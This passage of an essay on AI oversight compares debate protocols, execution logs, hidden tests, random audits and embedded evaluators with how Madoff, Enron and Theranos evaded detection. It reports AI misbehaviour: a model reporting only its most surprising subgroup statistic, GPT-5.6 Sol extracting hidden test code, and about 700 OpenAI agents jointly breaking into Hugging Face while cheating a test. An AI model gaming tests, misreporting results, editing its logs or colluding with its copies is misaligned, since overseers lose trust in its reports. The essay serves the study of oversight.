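If Alice lists only 50 papers, one wrong entry overturns her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, she loses immediately if he shows that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, so she has to use arguments that can survive a few mistakes.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the list of 66 papers and 50 for the list of 50. Bob can always choose so that he hits a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. If each claim rests on further claims, down through d levels, one run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least

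1 / ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 runs would catch one 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 at every level, checking every claim would mean examining about 970,000.

The rule also penalises an honest Alice if her true claim is delicate. Claims about software are often delicate, because a single wrong line can make a program unsafe. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions. Their guarantee also assumes that the judge is right about the last and smallest claim. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the last claim for the honest side to win, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

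### Evidence the model does not control

In a debate, the judge still depends heavily on what the models say. Madoff could not alter the DTC's records, and Wirecard could not answer on behalf of the Philippine banks. The closest equivalent to these outside sources for an AI model working on a computer is an execution record, a log kept by other software of each command the model runs and each file it changes.

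Li and colleagues mention an AI researcher that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then reports the most surprising one. Suppose it tests 200 subgroups in which there is no real effect, using the common 5% threshold. About ten will look significant by chance. An overseer can learn from the log that the model ran 200 tests, even though the finished paper reports only one plausible result. But the overseer has to keep the log where the model cannot edit it. Otherwise the overseer is relying on the model for an accurate record, as the SEC relied on Madoff in 1992 when it got the DTC's records from him.

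Tests that the model has not seen are another independent source of evidence. They work like the holes Freeport drilled beside Bre-X's, and Elasky and colleagues used them to decide which answers were correct. Tests can also be wrong, and the debate transcripts revealed mismatches between the instructions and the tests in another set of programming problems. Testers also have to keep the answers out of the model's reach, as METR learned when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code.

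Real outcomes would settle many questions, but they often come too late. A user sees a program crash immediately, while a flawed research plan may take years to fail, and an action that has already caused serious harm can't be taken back. Some errors never become visible, like the inaccurate blood results that Theranos patients had no way to notice.

All three of the 2026 experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers for scoring. The best evidence for debate therefore comes from tasks where it is least needed, since, as the DeepMind researchers point out, a developer who had the answers would simply train on them. They also warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

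### Patterns across many answers

Markopolos had 87 monthly returns to work with, while a developer can collect millions of answers from one model and look for patterns that no single answer would reveal.

Simple counts would have revealed some warning signs in the DeepMind experiment without an answer key. In the runs without a critic, the fake remarks from the judge or a critic spread to almost every solution, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. But a developer could not have relied on length alone, because the assessments also got shorter in all the runs with the weakened judge, including those in which a critic and a reply kept accuracy up.

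Random audits also work well when an AI gives a large number of answers. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a careful check of 3,000 answers chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automatic flags, like the tests for suspicious hedge funds, mostly pick out innocent cases when bad ones are rare, so they are mainly useful for choosing which answers to check more carefully.

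None of the three experiments tested a monitor of this kind. A sample of ordinary answers is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in rare, high-stakes situations.

### Auditors for AI companies

Overseeing an AI company is different from overseeing its models. An auditor of the company checks whether it tests its models as it claims and reports what it finds. An honest company can pass this audit and still be wrong about its model, because the model may have learned to satisfy the tests.

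The problems of company oversight look much more like Enron's. In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, Winecoff (2024) warned that because AI audits had no common professional standards, companies could hire firms for "audit washing" that would miss serious problems. At a workshop that year, the AI evaluator Rumman Chowdhury criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Many speakers there wanted legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems.

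In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

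**Access.** On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

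NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two levels of access below METR's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

METR is much better placed than the inspector at Theranos, who did not know that there was another room to ask about. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier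 AI lab." Others among the security professionals quoted with him in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the move without this reservation. His objection is strongest if METR tries to cover everything. A few people can investigate one incident thoroughly, and METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions.

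Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while selling it other services. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That would remove one conflict, but an evaluator who depends on a company's fees can still lose the contract. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid the problem if they can raise enough money.

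**Insiders.** Employees exposed more of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than any other group they ranked, so AI evaluators need developers' employees to be willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

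### How a model differs from a fraudster

Some differences between AI models and the people behind the seven frauds make oversight easier, and others make it harder.

| | In the frauds | With AI models | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Examiners could not question Madoff again as if for the first time | A tester can put a question to the same model thousands of times and change one detail | Easier |
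| Incentives | Overseers had little control over what the deceiver gained | The developer sets the training reward | Easier, if the reward is right |
| Knowledge of the lie | Somebody knew the truth and might confess | A model may give a convincing wrong answer without recognising it as false | Harder |
| Running out of money | Madoff eventually had to pay his customers | A wrong answer creates no debt | Harder |
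| Accomplices | Each had to agree, and Frank's engineer refused | A developer may run many copies of one model | Harder, if the copies misbehave together |
| Skill needed to check | A bank employee or a drilling crew could settle the main question | Perhaps nobody can check the answer unaided | Harder |

Copying also allows a form of cross-examination that is impossible with human witnesses. Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. A deliberately vague debater then has to commit to a clear claim early or risk contradicting its copy.

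Copies of the same AI model make poor independent judges, however. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of questions. If seven such judges make their mistakes independently, a majority will be wrong on only about 3%. If the seven are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong on 20%.

Carro and colleagues saw signs of this in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, some of which they had instructed to hold a false belief. Panels of seven copies were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When the copies discussed the answer, those in the minority often gave way, and they gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

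Copies of an AI can also act together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. A human fraudster would have had to recruit 700 accomplices one by one, and any of them might have gone to a reporter.

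The gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen is the hardest difference to study. The SEC's examiners could have understood Madoff's trades if they had asked for the records, so they lacked evidence more than skill. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

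Carro and colleagues found some evidence against a simple decline. Their human judges, who were probably the furthest behind the debaters, benefited, while several AI judges did not. The team calls this interpretation tentative because people and AI models differ in much more than ability. The DeepMind researchers note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, and that a person overseeing a far more capable system may face different kinds of failure.
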